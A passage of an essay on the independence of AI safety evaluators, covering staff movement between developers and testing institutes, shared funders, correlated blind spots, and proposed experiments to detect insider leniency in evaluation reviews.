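People often move between developers, testers and governments. METR's chief executive had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and the American institute's first head of AI safety had worked at OpenAI. The British institute's senior staff include former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees. Two of Apollo Research's founders left for Goodfire, and both organisations now have evaluators embedded at OpenAI.

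The same funders also support several kinds of organisation. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, supported Apollo when it started and has also given money to OpenAI. Leicht writes in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from about the time of OpenAI's o1 model, that many prominent testing organisations share funders with supposedly independent policy groups that want governments to use evaluations, so these groups in effect campaign for their sister organisations' future income. Leicht also mentions Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft SB 1047, an earlier Californian AI bill, while involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. The conflict of interest was eventually resolved, but Leicht thinks it reduced political support.

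Leicht gives this warning as a supporter who considers evaluations essential to AI policy. The essay doesn't show that a funder or former employer ever changed a test result. It also isn't obvious whether the pressure would make results more reassuring or more alarming. Developers gain from reassuring results, but Leicht points out that alarming ones attract attention to both developers and testers.

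As a remedy, Leicht suggests that testing organisations become ordinary commercial suppliers with less of a political mission, while government institutes or civil society groups decide which tests to order. This would separate testers from the people who campaign for testing. It would also make testers dependent on their customers, so it would help only if someone other than the developers paid. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture would not meet that condition.

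### Whether the community is agreeing with itself

Critics can argue from these facts that if institutes accept developers' methods because their staff learned them in the same places as the developers, their agreement is weak evidence that the methods are good.

Shared assumptions could make testers much more likely to miss the same dangerous ability. Suppose two testers each have a 20% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. If half of each tester's misses come from an assumption they share, both will miss it about 11% of the time. Adding a third tester with the same assumption lowers the chance that all three miss it only to about 10%, while adding an equally skilled tester whose mistakes are independent lowers it to about 2%.

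Defenders reply that the expertise is scarce. Few people outside the leading companies have worked with the largest models, and a tester without that experience may fail to draw out a model's full capabilities and wrongly report that it is safe. Financial regulators also hire people from banks because they understand the financial system better. And former colleagues can still criticise each other, as METR did when it found the error in Anthropic's account of its staff survey.

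Some of the people who receive these standards are sceptical of them. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications that criticise AI benchmarks. They work for the research centre of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI rules. They warn against trusting benchmarks too much and want people to examine safety tests as closely as the models. Their review shows that officials in Brussels have access to advice from outside the testers' circle. Because they looked only for critical publications, it can't show how common bad tests are.

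The scarcity of evaluators explains why people move between these organisations, but an institute with good reasons to hire from OpenAI can still inherit OpenAI's blind spots. The scarcity may not be permanent. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) calls for a separate discipline of model measurement and argues that this would require social change, partly because AI researchers give work on data little prestige. Such a discipline could train evaluators whose careers don't depend on developers.

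Leicht describes a "rabbit-duck problem", named after the drawing that people can see as either animal. When a model does something dangerous after testers prompt it to, worried readers concentrate on the behaviour and sceptical readers on the prompt. Researchers could compare interpretations by giving identical logs to evaluators from the AI safety community and to equally skilled specialists with no ties to it, such as security testers who have never worked in AI. If both groups reached similar conclusions, shared training would be a poor explanation for the agreement. If only the insiders agreed with each other, shared training would look like a much stronger explanation.

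Researchers could use career records to test whether evaluators are lenient towards former employers. Suppose former OpenAI staff raised a serious objection in 35% of their reviews of OpenAI, compared with 50% for other reviewers. Researchers would need about 170 reviews from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, far more than outsiders have published. They would also have to consider whether former staff object less because they understand the company's methods better.

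An experiment with planted mistakes would be more practical. Organisers could write evaluation reports that each contain a fault, such as a survey whose lowest answer is "below 50%", and randomly attribute them to a well-known laboratory or an unfamiliar one. If insiders missed more faults under the well-known name, they would be trusting the laboratory instead of checking the work. If they missed the same faults under both names and unconnected specialists found them, the cause would more likely be an assumption insiders share. If insiders found most of the faults under either name and unconnected specialists found few, that would be good evidence that scarce expertise explains who evaluates AI.
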